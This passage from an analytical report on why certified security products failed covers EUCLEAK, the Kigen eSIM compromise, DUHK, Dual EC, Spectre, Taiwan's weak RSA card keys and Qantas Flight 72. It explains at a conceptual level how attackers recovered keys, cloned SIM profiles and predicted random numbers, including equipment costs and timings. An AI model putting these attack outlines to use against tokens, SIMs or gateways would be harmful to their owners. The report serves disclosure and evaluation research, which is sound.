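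But Infineon's m had only 32 bits, while k had up to 256. An attacker therefore has at most about four billion masks to try, and can use the public number r to recognise the right k. Once Roche had the masked number, he found k in seconds.

Getting the masked number was much harder. Early in 2022 Roche noticed that each step of the algorithm took longer when the two numbers being divided differed more in length. An attack he built on this observation in 2023 failed, and he closed the project. He reopened it in 2024 and worked out from the recordings how the chip carried out each division. This exposed further timing differences, which together with the first were enough to recover the masked number.

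A YubiKey does not export its private keys, so Roche could not use one to check his guesses. He practised on a cheap programmable card from the manufacturer Feitian, which had a similar Infineon chip and let him load his own keys. The card also verified signatures, a task that involves no secret. Infineon had left the mask out of verification, so Roche could observe the algorithm unmasked.

### What the attack requires

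The attacker must open the token's case, hold a probe over the chip and record signatures for a few minutes. Roche recorded 200 signatures from the YubiKey, picked six, and recovered the key from five. He estimated that an attacker would need the token for less than an hour, including the time to open and close the case, but he did not work out how to reseal the case without the owner noticing.

The analysis afterwards took about 24 hours, most of it spent sorting signal shapes by hand. Roche expected an automated version to take less than an hour. The basic equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. For the YubiKey he used a better oscilloscope, which added about €30,000, though he was confident that the cheaper one would have worked.

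A successful attack copies the token for only one account. The token uses a separate key for every website, so the attacker needs another recording for each additional account. If the website also requires a password, the attacker needs that too. Roche therefore advised people to keep using their tokens, since stolen passwords are a far more common danger than borrowed tokens.

Roche demonstrated the full attack on the Feitian card and the YubiKey. All YubiKey 5 series tokens with firmware older than 5.7 have the flaw. On a newer Infineon chip, the Optiga Trust M, he confirmed the same timing differences but did not extract a key, and on an Infineon TPM he saw only that the algorithm was the same. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied that these chips were vulnerable, but it later changed the code. Roche suspected every Infineon security chip that used Infineon's own cryptographic library.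 Passports, cryptocurrency wallets and cars may contain such chips, but he did not test any of these. Large card manufacturers such as Thales and IDEMIA usually write their own libraries, which limits the damage.

### Three earlier leaks

Researchers had extracted ECDSA keys from certified chips before. The simplest cases are Minerva and TPM-Fail, both discovered in 2019. To compute r, a chip multiplies a point on the curve by the secret number k. On the affected chips, the time this took depended on k, and no masking hid the variation. An attacker could in principle measure it by timing the chip's replies, without a probe.

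The third case, *A Side Journey to Titan* (2021), concerned Google's Titan login token and its NXP chip. Roche and three colleagues found that NXP's multiplication ran in constant time, but k was unmasked and the emissions differed slightly according to its bits. In his 2025 talk, Roche said it took six hours to record 6,000 signatures, six hours to process them and half an hour for the final search. The software kept only the 156 signatures that revealed a usable run of bits. Seven of those were wrong, so it tried random selections until one produced the key. The attacker needed the token for about ten hours in total, and the equipment cost about €12,000. Unlike EUCLEAK, the attack required opening the chip's package as well as the token's case, because the signal was so faint. The team had practised on a related NXP smart card, certified at EAL5+ in 2015, and extracted a key from that card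 too.

| Case | Chips | What depended on k | Protection of k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva, 2019 | Inside Secure AT90SC | Duration of the multiplication | None |
| TPM-Fail, 2019 | TPMs from Intel and STMicroelectronics | Duration of the multiplication | None |
| Titan, 2021 | NXP A7005a and its siblings | Emissions during a constant-time multiplication | None |
| EUCLEAK, 2024 | Infineon chips with Infineon's library | Duration of the steps in the inversion | 32-bit mask |

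Infineon had thus done more to protect k than the other manufacturers. Roche looked for a weakness in its multiplication first and found none.

### Fourteen years of certificates

Roche checked the public certificates to see how often evaluators had examined the vulnerable library. He counted 77 certification reports between 2010 and 2024, and 27 shorter reports on minor changes. The TPMs were certified at AVA_VAN.4 and the other chips at AVA_VAN.5. The two levels differ only in the assumed attacker, and FMV, the defence agency that runs Sweden's certification scheme, instructs evaluators to use the same method for both.

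The YubiKey's chip had an EAL6+ certificate. The Feitian card had an EAL5+ certificate and contained the M7892 B11, the same model that had generated the weak ROCA keys.

The library received less scrutiny than a reader might infer from the figure of 80. The 77 reports cover only 19 chip models, so each model was certified about four times on average, and each recertification builds on the one before. The reports also aren't independent opinions, because one laboratory, TÜV Informationstechnik, carried out all the evaluations, and BSI certified all but two of the chips.

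### How evaluators score an attack

No chip resists every attack, so laboratories need a rule for deciding which attacks count against a chip. For smart cards, they score each attack in points, based on the effort it takes. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out the current European rules. These come from a working group of the European certification bodies and the smart card industry.

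Evaluators give each attack two scores and add them. The "identification" score measures the work of inventing the attack and showing that it succeeds. The "exploitation" score measures the work of repeating it on another device with instructions from the first attacker. According to O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, a product resists attackers of high potential if the lowest-scoring successful attack totals 31 points or more, and those of moderate potential if it totals 25 to 30. A chip with AVA_VAN.5 must therefore have no known attack below 31, and a TPM with AVA_VAN.4 none below 25.

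Thiebeauld (2015) gives an example in which a laboratory extracts an encryption key from a secure element through a side channel. Identifying the attack scores 17 points: 3 for taking less than a month, 5 for needing an expert, 6 for needing closely guarded design information and 3 for specialised equipment. Repeating the attack scores another 9, for a total of 26, so the chip would fail AVA_VAN.5.

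ENISA's tables give a rough score for EUCLEAK as well:

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | More than a month: 5 | A day to a week: 4 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Number of samples | Fewer than ten: 0 | Fewer than ten: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Special test samples | None: 0 | Not applicable |
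| Total | 13 | 10 |

This is an unofficial estimate, and several entries are debatable. A laboratory might say that only an expert could repeat the attack (2 more points), that inventing it took over four months (1 more), and that the Feitian card served as a special test sample (2 more). These changes would raise the total from 23 to 28, which is above the limit for AVA_VAN.4 but still below the limit for AVA_VAN.5.

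The points for knowledge matter most. If an evaluator had found the leak by reading the source code and assumed that an attacker would need the code too, the 6 points for critical design information would have raised the higher estimate to 34, and the chip would have passed. Roche carried out the attack without the code. Under the rules, evaluators should rate the easiest route to the key, but an evaluator who has the code may find it hard to judge how far an attacker would get without it.

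Scoring is similarly difficult when an attack takes longer to find than an evaluator has. Slegers, a consultant on Common Criteria evaluations, compared two ways of scoring such an attack. Counting more than six months of work as 5 points can give a total as low as 24, while counting it as "not practical" makes the score infinite and excludes the attack from consideration. Under ENISA's rules, evaluators are expected to estimate the time an attack would take beyond their own limit, but only where measurements support the estimate.

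### What the manufacturers and BSI did

Roche informed Infineon, Yubico, Feitian and the German and French authorities in April 2024. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, was already replacing Infineon's library with its own and released firmware 5.7 with the new code on 6 May. Tokens sold before then keep the flaw because their firmware can't be updated. Yubico regarded the risk as low. heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*, a German news report, says that Yubico would consider replacements case by case, but early customer accounts indicated that it was turning individuals down.

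By 26 July Infineon had a working patch that made the mask as long as k. It offered Roche a patched TPM to test, but he declined because he could hardly confirm the change without the source code, and he left the check to the certification laboratory.

On 3 July, two months before the flaw became public, one of the older chip models received a new certificate that no longer covered any of the cryptographic libraries. A flaw in the library was therefore outside the certificate's scope.

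BSI told heise online that German passports, identity cards and residence permits were safe. Some had contained Infineon chips of the affected series, but not with Infineon's library. In October 2024 Infineon had three patched TPM firmware versions recertified, as the consultancy Secorvo (2024) noted, while most other manufacturers whose products might have the flaw said nothing. BSI confirmed the new certificates to heise online (*EUCLEAK*) and said that it was still analysing other products based on Infineon's chips. BSI left manufacturers to inform their own customers.

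Infineon had made no public statement by the spring of 2025. A table in *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2025) lists a corrected library version for every chip family except the oldest, which is the one used in the YubiKey. The paper also lists twelve new certificates, of which three are for the patched TPMs and the other nine are labelled "Vulnerable ECC Library".

BSI (2025) recertified one of those nine chips in July 2025 at EAL6 with one addition. The certificate covers the corrected library, 3.35.001, and three older versions that Roche lists as affected. BSI again reports resistance to attacks of high potential, on the usual condition that card developers follow Infineon's instructions. The manuals for the three older versions are dated 16 August 2024, shortly before Roche published. They may warn developers against the leaking function, in which case the certificate is formally correct. But as with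 ROCA, a buyer cannot see this from the list of certified versions.

The security consultancy NCC Group reproduced Roche's attack in two weeks with equipment built in its own laboratory (Kondziela, 2025, *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*). The result therefore did not depend on some peculiarity of Roche's set-up.

There is less sign that laboratories have changed how they evaluate chips. The history of ENISA's scoring rules lists two changes for the February 2025 version, a clarification of who may see the most sensitive design information and a reference to new rules on composite products. Eurosmart describes the optional modules of the 2026 protection profiles as covering authentication, data loading, access control and test features. O'Donoghue, who chairs a group of attack experts at the industry association GlobalPlatform, criticised the scoring method in May 2026, but for other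 reasons. He considers it too narrowly designed for smart cards and physical attacks, and poorly suited to connected devices that attackers reach over a network. The laboratories' confidential catalogue of attacks may well include EUCLEAK by now.

### Whether the laboratory should have found the leak

The certificates covered this kind of flaw. According to BSI's 2025 report, the chip must keep keys confidential while it performs elliptic-curve functions, and the library includes countermeasures against side-channel analysis. Slegers found the same requirement in both generations of the protection profile. The report repeats the exclusion that mattered for ROCA, but the wording concerns encryption and decryption, whereas ECDSA signs messages. A chip that leaks a key while using a sound algorithm has exactly the problem that the leakage requirement addresses. Weak evaluation therefore explains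 the failure better than a scope limit or a badly written requirement does.

The attacker must have the device, open it and own a laboratory, which matters to a YubiKey owner deciding whether to worry. Roche said in 2025 that nobody had exploited a side channel in a certified product outside research. These requirements don't excuse the evaluation, because AVA_VAN.5 exists to test chips against people with a device, a laboratory and time. By the estimate above, EUCLEAK was also within the effort that such a chip has to resist.

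Limited time is a better defence for the evaluators. ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip at AVA_VAN.5, which must cover every kind of attack. Roche's project spanned two years, although with long pauses. In his talk he named time constraints and evaluators' cognitive biases as possible causes of the missed flaws. But he spent most of his effort reconstructing code that the laboratory could read. Evaluators can also ask for special samples with known keys or with countermeasures switched off, while Roche had to use a card from a shop. He concluded that an evaluation with access to the code should catch such flaws.

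The attack was also new, which counts in the laboratory's favour. As far as Roche knows, nobody had shown before that this version of the Euclidean algorithm leaks through a side channel. Earlier attacks concerned a binary variant. He quotes a 2020 paper that reported no known attack on the ordinary version and called it "considered safe in this context", but left the question open. His own failure in 2023 suggests that a competent evaluator could have noticed the varying step times, spent a few weeks trying to exploit them and given up.

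However, the rules don't limit the attacker to published methods. ENISA defines an expert partly by the ability to devise new attack techniques. Cryptographers had also known since 2001 that a few leaked bits of k can reveal an ECDSA key, which is why Roche was surprised to see k go through a variable-length computation. An evaluator with the source code could see both the variable length and the 32-bit mask, and could have objected to them without completing an attack. Replacing the short mask with a long one was a small change, and Infineon had it working about three months after Roche's first message.

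The evidence of weak evaluation is therefore clearer than it was for ROCA, although the full method for recovering the key from the timing differences was unknown until 2024.

Reuse of earlier results helps explain why the flaw lasted so long. BSI states that its July 2025 recertification reused specific results from the previous one, and the laboratories that evaluate finished cards rely on the chip's certificate. If the first evaluators accepted the inversion code, later ones had little reason to re-examine it. BSI's guidance does set limits on reuse, including a 2017 note on how long old chip tests remain valid. But Minerva and TPM-Fail, both made public in 2019, had given evaluators a reason to look again at how chips handle k. BSI recertified the Feitian card's chip in 2020 and the YubiKey's chip as late as 2022.

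## Flaws that lay outside the certificate or inside the standard

Outsiders cannot fully explain ROCA or EUCLEAK because the evaluators' records are confidential. Some other failures are easier to explain because public documents show that the certificate excluded the faulty part or that the standard permitted the fault. Most of the products involved were certified below the highest level, so they are poor evidence of how often the strictest evaluations fail, but they clearly show how scope limits and specification gaps arise.

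### Encrypted USB sticks and the program that unlocked them

In December 2009, the German security company SySS reported that it could open encrypted USB sticks from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim without the password. Some had FIPS 140-2 certificates at level 2, the second-lowest of four levels, so this report includes them only for comparison.

The sticks encrypted their contents with 256-bit AES, a standard cipher that SySS did not break. The owner typed a password into a Windows program, which checked it and then told the stick to decrypt. According to a news report quoted in *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked* (Schneier, 2010), the program sent the same string of characters after every successful check, whatever the password. The string was also the same for every stick of that type, so an attacker who knew it could skip the password check. In a sound design, the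 stick's key would depend on the password, so an attacker would gain nothing by skipping the check.

A FIPS 140 certificate covers a cryptographic module with a defined boundary, and the Windows program was outside it. In a talk on flash security, LaPedis (2010) used the SySS attack to show why buyers need to know where this boundary runs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cracked USB drives show NIST certification is not so secure* reports that Kingston recalled its affected models, while Verbatim and SanDisk issued software updates and said that the fault was in the program on the PC, not in the device. *More flash drive firms warn of security flaw; NIST investigates* (2010), a news story reposted by newsonline-it, indicates that NIST, the US agency behind FIPS 140, looked into the matter.

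Press reports disagree about how many of the sticks were certified. Infosecurity Magazine says all of them were. Route Fifty's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010) names the certified SanDisk and Verbatim editions and says the other affected models had no certificate.

There is reason to doubt the vendors' account, which places the flaw entirely outside the certificate's scope. The stick itself accepted a string unrelated to the owner's password. A new Windows program alone could not have solved the problem, because an attacker could still send the old string, so the update must also have changed what the stick accepted. In *Secure USB Flaw Exposed*, Bruneau (2010) relays a colleague's observation that the fixed content was the stick's internal encryption key, identical on every device because that made manufacturing easier. If so, part of the flaw was inside the module,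 and a laboratory that examined how the module managed its keys should have objected.

Buyers would have expected the certificate to cover the password check, because they bought the stick and its program as one product and typing the password was the only part of the security they saw.

### An eSIM card that ran unverified programs

An eSIM is a mobile phone subscription in the form of software, stored as a "profile" on a security chip in the phone. The chip can hold profiles from several operators. In 2025, the research lab Security Explorations announced that it had broken an eSIM card from Kigen, formerly part of the chip designer Arm. Security Explorations' *eSIM security* describes how the lab extracted the private key the card uses to prove it is genuine.

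With this key, the researchers could pose as the card and download profiles from Vodafone, Orange, T-Mobile and other operators in readable form, including their secret keys. They used only profiles they had bought themselves. In a test on Orange's network in Poland, they installed the same profile in two phones. Once they switched on the second phone, it received the subscriber's calls and text messages, and the first received nothing. An attacker could use such a copy to intercept login codes that banks and email providers send by text message.

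The card runs small programs written for Java Card, a version of Java for smart cards. Oracle maintains the specification. Before a program runs, a tool called a bytecode verifier should check that the program uses each piece of data according to its type. Many cards lack the memory and computing power for this check, so it usually takes place on an ordinary computer before the program is loaded onto the card.

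Security Explorations loaded a program that had not gone through this check. The program treated an array (a list of values with a stored length) as a different kind of object. On Kigen's card, the array's length occupied the same place in memory as an ordinary field of the other object, so the program could overwrite the length. If it changed the stored length of a 10-byte array to 60,000, the card would let it read and write tens of thousands of bytes beyond the array's real end, where other programs and operators keep their data. The lab had reported flaws of this type to Oracle in 2019, and Oracle had dismissed them as "security concerns".

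The researchers also needed the right keys to load the program, so they used a test profile whose keys were publicly available in a specification from GSMA, the mobile industry's association.

#### What the certificate assumed

The card's software had a lower assurance level than the security chips in passports. GSMA's *eSA Certified Products* lists the association's own certification scheme at EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5 and stricter security at the development site. GSMA says manufacturers could also choose other routes, but all required an evaluation against attackers with high attack potential. Security Explorations lists "EAL4/5 certification" among the card's protections and notes that Infineon advertises EAL6+ for the underlying chip's product line. That rating would not cover Kigen's software.

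GSMA's *Embedded UICC for Consumer Devices Protection Profile*, the template for evaluating eSIM software, assumes that someone verifies programs before loading them. It requires the card's environment to ensure that programs behave safely, and a note adds that this requirement "implies the objective OE.VERIFICATION" from the Java Card protection profile. Version 3.2 of that profile, *Java Card System*, defines the objective as verifying every program at least once before it runs. It assumes that this happens off the card and excludes on-card verifiers from its scope.

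GSMA's profile lists malicious programs on the card as a threat, and gives direct access to the fields of Java objects as an example. However, much of the defence depends on the underlying Java Card software and on the programs behaving well, and the profile places both outside the part it covers. A reader could easily miss this, because it becomes clear only in the later pages, which match each threat to a defence.

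Nobody had made sure the assumption was true. Security Explorations' *GSMA Inquiry Around eUICC / eSA Certification Scheme* (2025) reproduces GSMA's answers to the lab's questions. GSMA said that none of its specifications for downloading eSIMs required verification, and that the vulnerabilities "were not within the scope of the initial programme". In Security Explorations' *Oracle Response to eUICC Compromise Notification* (2025), Oracle denied any flaw in the Java Card specification, which makes verification mandatory, and said that each industry must organise how programs reach its cards.

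The assumption made sense for the cards Java Card was designed for. In *Security Issues regarding GSMA eSIMs / eUICCs + Javacard* (laforge, 2025), the telecom engineer Harald Welte explains that a bank is the only party able to load programs onto its cards and has every reason to check them. An eSIM chip holds profiles from operators that compete and answer to different governments. Each operator can load programs into its own profile, so the security of every profile depends on the most careless or hostile operator. Welte thinks anyone who knew the 2019 findings should have seen the problem when the industry moved to eSIMs.

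#### The dispute over the cause

Kigen paid the researchers $30,000, patched its cards and announced the flaw in July 2025. Kigen's *Patches Distributed and All Customers Notified* (2025) attributes the vulnerability to GSMA's test profile. It says an attacker needs both physical access to the card and the published keys, and that most eSIM chips are not vulnerable. The company told the press that the attack affected one product variant, intended for development, according to The Hacker News' *eSIM Vulnerability* (2025).

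The test profile let the researchers load their program, but an underlying Java Card weakness let the program take over the card. GSMA's *Preventing the misuse of an eUICC Profile* (2025) acknowledges that any other profile would have had the same problem if an attacker knew its keys. Security Explorations also found the Java Card weakness on a Kigen card sold at retail with a different software version. The lab believes that an attacker with the keys could load the program by text message, but it only simulated this.

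The lab's suspicion that all eSIMs are vulnerable has less support. It tested a card from another manufacturer, Giesecke+Devrient, and found that unverified programs could confuse data types on that card too. But the card stored array lengths where a program could not overwrite them, so the same attack did not work.

This failure is a scope limit, because certification rested on the assumption that verification would be done. It is also a specification gap, because GSMA's rules did not require anyone to perform the verification on which its protection profile depended. It may also reflect an evaluation weakness. The Kigen card's own type checks examined only the most recent value in the program's working memory, and the lab reported more than 100 places where they failed. Evaluators who tested those checks against a malicious program should have noticed the failures, but GSMA's answer suggests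 that they were not required to run such a test.

Operators would have expected the certificate to cover this. They trust the chip with their secret keys, even though it also runs their competitors' programs, because it is supposed to keep the programs apart.

GSMA has since replaced the published test keys and now recommends verifying every program. The Hacker News reports that the next specifications will make this mandatory. In March 2026, Kigen announced that its eSIM products had passed GSMA's certification scheme, according to IoT Now's *Kigen GSMA eSA certified eSIMs bring security patching at scale* (2026). GSMA had said in June 2025 that it was reconsidering the scheme's scope, so an operator would still have to check whether the new certificate covers malicious programs.

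### Processor leaks underneath a separation kernel

A separation kernel is a small operating system that divides one computer into compartments, such as one for secret data and one for unclassified data, and lets information pass between them only along permitted paths. Some vendors have had their kernels evaluated at high assurance levels. The kernel relies on the processor to enforce the divisions, and in January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that leaks data across them on many processors.

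Spectre exploits the way processors work ahead. Suppose a program is allowed to read only entries 0 to 15 of a table, and an attacker requests entry 1,000. The program checks the request, but while the processor waits for the result, it may predict that the request is valid and fetch the entry. If entry 1,000 contains 42, and the program uses that value to choose which location in a second table to read, the processor reads location 42. When the check fails, the processor discards its work, but location 42 is still in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. The attacker times a read from every location in the second table, finds that location 42 is the fastest to read, and learns that the secret value is 42.

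Spectre does not change any of the program results described in the processor's manual. A kernel can therefore pass an evaluation that assumes the processor behaves as documented and still run on hardware that leaks data, because the leak is outside the evaluation's scope. Whether a particular certified kernel is affected depends on the processor, how the kernel shares it between compartments, and how thoroughly the evaluators examined timing, so the discovery of Spectre did not by itself disprove any certificate.

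Buyers would have expected a separation kernel to protect them here above all, since its whole purpose is to keep compartments apart. The evaluators had a better excuse than in the other cases. They knew that programs sharing a cache can learn about each other through timing, but before the discovery of Spectre they had no reason to think that a processor would fetch forbidden data. Processor manufacturers and software companies responded with updates that restrict the processor's guessing or clear its traces.

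### A random number generator with a key from the test manual

Encryption devices need random numbers for their keys, and US government rules prescribe how to produce them. For decades, the approved methods included a generator from the banking standards ANSI X9.17 and X9.31. *Practical state recovery attacks against legacy RNG implementations* (Cohney, Green and Heninger, 2018) showed that some validated products used this generator with a hard-coded key, which let eavesdroppers reconstruct the numbers. The attack is called DUHK, for "Don't Use Hard-coded Keys".

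The generator relies on a cipher with a fixed key K. If E(x) stands for the encryption of x with K, each step consists of three calculations:

I = E(T)

R = E(I ⊕ V)

V′ = E(R ⊕ I)

T is the current time, V is the generator's secret state, R is the random number it outputs, and V′ is the state for the next step. The operation ⊕ compares two bit strings and gives a 1 wherever they differ.

An attacker who knows K and sees one output R has to guess only the time T. Encrypting T gives I, and the third formula then gives the next state V′ without the old state V. The attacker can check the guess against a second output and from then on predict everything the generator produces, apart from small uncertainties about the time. Internet encryption protocols make it easy to see an output, because devices send each other random numbers unencrypted before they agree on a secret key. If the same generator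 also makes the secret, an eavesdropper can compute it.

Cryptographers pointed out in 1998 that the generator is insecure if an attacker learns K. NIST's description nevertheless specified only K's length and that K should be used for nothing else. It did not cover how to create K or whether each device should have its own.

Cohney and colleagues investigated how manufacturers had handled this by reading the public security policies that accompany FIPS 140-2 certificates. Of the 288 vendors with validated X9.31 generators, 127 did not mention where the key came from, and 149 described a method that appeared safe. The remaining 12 vendors, with 40 product lines between them, documented a fixed key, in phrases such as "hard-coded in the module".

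The researchers could obtain the software of only one of the twelve products, FortiOS version 4, which runs firewalls and gateways from the American company Fortinet. According to the security policy, the key was "generated external to the module", but every copy they examined contained the same key, the sample value that NIST had published for testing implementations of the generator.

With this key, they reconstructed the generator's state in under a second and decrypted a connection to a Fortinet gateway. They then scanned the internet and found 23,517 devices that used Fortinet's default web certificate and were vulnerable to the attack on the generator. In total, they found more than 25,000 vulnerable devices. The true number was probably higher, because the scan could find only devices that exposed their administration page or answered connection requests from unknown sources.

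The other eleven cases are less certain. Cisco agreed with the researchers' reading of its documents but could not find the source code to check. BeCrypt said the only fixed key in its library was for self-tests. Some devices may have used a different key for each unit and stored it in tamper-resistant memory, which would make an attack much harder. Fortinet released a patch in November 2016, a month after the researchers contacted the company.

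This is a gap in the specification, because a vendor could follow the description of the generator exactly and still ship the same key in every device. Since even level 1 of FIPS 140-2 requires approved algorithms, the gap was the same at all four levels. But the specification did not force this mistake, and most of the vendors who explained their key had avoided it.

Cohney and colleagues also blame the laboratories, because the vendors had described the weakness in documents that the laboratories were supposed to review. The criticism is fair, since the laboratories only needed to know a result that had been in the literature since 1998. In reply, NIST named the skills and workload of laboratory staff among the problems with validation and said that it was moving to automated tests. Automation would not necessarily have caught this flaw. An affected device would pass a test that supplies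 a known key and compares the outputs with the expected values, and the researchers note that its outputs look perfectly random to anyone without the key.

NIST began phasing out the generator in 2011 and removed it from the approved list in January 2016, without giving a reason. Buyers of a gateway meant to keep communications private would have assumed that a validated random number generator was unpredictable.

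### Dual EC DRBG and its possible back door

A careful manufacturer could make up for what the X9.31 generator's standard left out. Dual EC DRBG, another generator that NIST standardised, was more troubling because its possible weakness was part of the design.

The generator uses two public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. At each step it multiplies Q by its secret state to get the output, and multiplies P by the same state to get the next state. If P and Q are unrelated, the output does not help anyone find the next state. But whoever chose the points could have picked a secret number d first and set P = dQ. They could then multiply an output by d to get the next state and predict all later outputs.

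The trick also works with powers of ordinary numbers, which are easy to check by hand. If we take remainders on division by 23, then Q = 5 and d = 3 give P = 5³ = 125, which leaves 10. If the secret state is 7, the output is 5⁷, which leaves 17, and the next state is 10⁷, which leaves 14. An eavesdropper who sees 17 and knows d can find that next state by computing 17³, which also leaves 14. Anyone could find d by trial with numbers this small, but the search is infeasible on a real curve, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone knows d.

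Cohney and colleagues recount how the suspicion grew. In 2006, a cryptographer noted that the argument for the generator's security required Q to be random. Two others then showed that someone who chose the points and knew d could recover the state from 32 consecutive bytes of output. In 2013, the *New York Times* and ProPublica reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency had subverted the standard. Newspapers have not published the document that mentions Dual EC by name, and nobody has proved that the agency knew d. NIST withdrew its support after the reports and deleted the generator from the standard in June 2015.

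Someone did exploit the design, though with different points. In 2015, the network equipment maker Juniper revealed that an unknown party had altered the software of its ScreenOS gateways and inserted new parameters for Dual EC. The intruder could probably decrypt customers' traffic. Juniper had made the attack practical when it switched from X9.31 to Dual EC. At the same time, it lengthened the random numbers that its gateways send unencrypted, from 20 bytes to 32, which is enough for an efficient attack.

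Dual EC is the clearest specification gap among these cases. A laboratory that checks whether a product implements the standard correctly will approve the weakness, however thorough the check. Both FIPS 140 validation and buyers relied on NIST to approve only sound algorithms. The damage was limited because few products used the generator. Besides ScreenOS, Cohney and colleagues know of only one other important case, a software library from the company RSA.

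### Taiwan's citizen cards

Since 2003, Taiwan has issued smart cards that citizens use to file tax returns and sign documents online. Each card generates its own RSA keys, and the authorities publish the public keys in a directory. Bernstein, Chang and colleagues downloaded more than two million different 1,024-bit keys from this directory and factored 184 of them (*Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards*, 2013).

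They first looked for keys that had a prime in common. Suppose one citizen's public number is 11,413 and another's is 12,827. Factoring either one takes some searching, but finding their greatest common divisor is quick. Subtracting the first from the second leaves 1,414. Dividing 11,413 by 1,414 leaves a remainder of 101, and 101 divides 1,414 exactly, so it divides both public numbers. Dividing each by 101 gives the other primes, 113 and 127. The method works just as well with 300-digit numbers. The researchers used a faster procedure that handles the whole collection at once instead of comparing keys pair by pair. It took 45 minutes on four processor cores and broke 103 keys.

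Two cards with working random number generators would never produce the same 512-bit prime, but here one prime appeared in 46 keys. That prime was 2⁵¹¹ + 2⁵¹⁰ + 761, the first prime after the number written in binary as two ones followed by 510 zeros. The generator had evidently produced only zeros. The card then set the top two bits to one, as it did for every key, and counted upwards to the next prime. Another prime, shared by seven keys, consisted almost entirely of the repeated pattern 001.

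These patterns let the researchers guess primes that had appeared only once. They listed the primes that short repeating patterns would produce, tried them on every key, and brought the total to 125 factored keys. Some primes followed a pattern except for a stretch of wrong bits. The researchers used Coppersmith's method, on which the ROCA attack later built, to find these, which raised the total to 184 keys, including 81 that shared no prime with any other key.

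#### Chip, operating mode or card software

The cards had two certificates, neither at the top of its scale. SmartFacts' *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards*, the researchers' website, describes both. Germany's BSI had certified the chip, made by the Japanese company Renesas, at EAL4+ after an evaluation by T-Systems. The finished card, from Chunghwa Telecom, had a FIPS 140-2 Level 2 certificate after tests by the laboratory DOMUS.

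The initial fault was in the chip, whose hardware random number generator sometimes failed. Such failures are a known danger, and the chip offered health tests to detect them, but these tests were switched off on some of the cards. MOICA, which issues the cards, confirmed this and estimated that about 10,000 cards had gone out with the tests off. Later cards used a "FIPS mode" that turned the tests on.

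The card software made the problem worse. Designers normally pass the raw output of a hardware generator through a further function that smooths out irregularities, and the visible patterns in the primes show that these cards did not. Post-processing would not have fixed a card whose generator put out only zeros, because it cannot create randomness where there is none. The decisive mistake was running the cards without the tests, which could have stopped such a card from making a key.

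The chip's certificate left the post-processing of random numbers to the developer of the card software, and the card's certificate applied only in FIPS mode. Formally, then, the weak keys came from a product outside its certified configuration, which is a scope limit. Bernstein and colleagues don't accept this as a full excuse. They point out that neither certificate prevented the card from offering an unsafe mode, which is a specification gap, and that neither evaluation noticed that the generator could fail so badly.

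It is harder to say whether the evaluators should have noticed. The failures were obvious when they occurred, but the researchers found only 184 bad keys among two million, and a laboratory that tested a few chips might never have seen one. The evidence that the evaluation was inadequate is therefore weaker than the evidence for the other two explanations.

MOICA at first treated the problem as one of individual keys. The researchers sent it the 103 keys with shared primes in April 2012, and it revoked those certificates and replaced those citizens' cards. This was not enough, because a faulty generator can also produce a prime that no other key shares but that an attacker can still guess, as it did for the other 81 keys. After receiving a longer list in June 2013, MOICA revoked the additional certificates and began contacting 408 registration offices to trace the remaining cards from the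 faulty batch.

Citizens could not protect themselves. MOICA told them that their cards were FIPS-accredited and that the private key never left the card, but they could not see which mode the card was in when an official inserted it into the machine and had the card generate a key.

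## What accident investigations found in safety-certified software

Accident investigators can obtain the design documents, safety analyses and test reports and interview the engineers, so they usually learn more about a failure than researchers who find flaws in certified chips. They can also publish an account of the causes.

These cases also involve no attacker. A fault in train or aircraft software does harm only if the input that triggers it arises on its own, whereas an attacker searches for that input. Years of operation without a failure are therefore much better evidence of safety than of security.

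### The top grades in aviation and rail

The 1992 standard DO-178B divides aviation software into five levels, A to E. Level A applies to software that could contribute to a "catastrophic" failure, meaning the loss of the aircraft or deaths. Regulators expect such failures less than once in a billion flight hours. But according to US guidance described in *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report on Qantas Flight 72, it is infeasible to estimate how many errors remain in a program. Level A therefore prescribes how thoroughly engineers must develop and check the software, and does not measure its failure rate.

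Rail signalling uses four safety integrity levels, of which SIL 4 is the highest. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), explains that European rules for train control associate SIL 4 with at most one dangerous failure in a billion hours. This figure refers to random failures, such as a component wearing out. Software mistakes are not random in this sense, so the standards again rely on a prescribed development process.

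### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when it suddenly pitched nose-down, throwing almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. The aircraft pitched down again less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

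The flight control computers had commanded both movements. They push the nose down if the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, becomes large enough to risk a stall. Three sensor units supply this angle to the computers. One had begun to send brief false values, or spikes, probably because it attached the label of one measurement to the value of another.

For most measurements, the computers used the middle one of the three values, so a single bad value had no effect. This did not work well for the angle of attack, because sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the aircraft. In a sideways slip both could be wrong in the same way and outvote sensor 1 on the left. The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, with these safeguards:

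1. If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle value, the computers kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
2. If the difference lasted more than one second, they rejected that sensor unit for the rest of the flight.
3. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, they accepted the next average of sensors 1 and 2 without first comparing it with sensor 3 or limiting how far it could jump.

A spike shorter than a second started the 1.2-second period without getting the unit rejected. If a second spike was under way when the period ended, it went straight into the calculation. Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in a simulation with a true angle of 2.3° and a spike of 50.6°, which average about 26°. Two protections responded to this average, one with 4° of elevator movement and the other with 6°. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's control stick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

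Redundant computers did not help, because they used the same algorithm. After the first pitch-down, control passed to another computer, which ordered the second.

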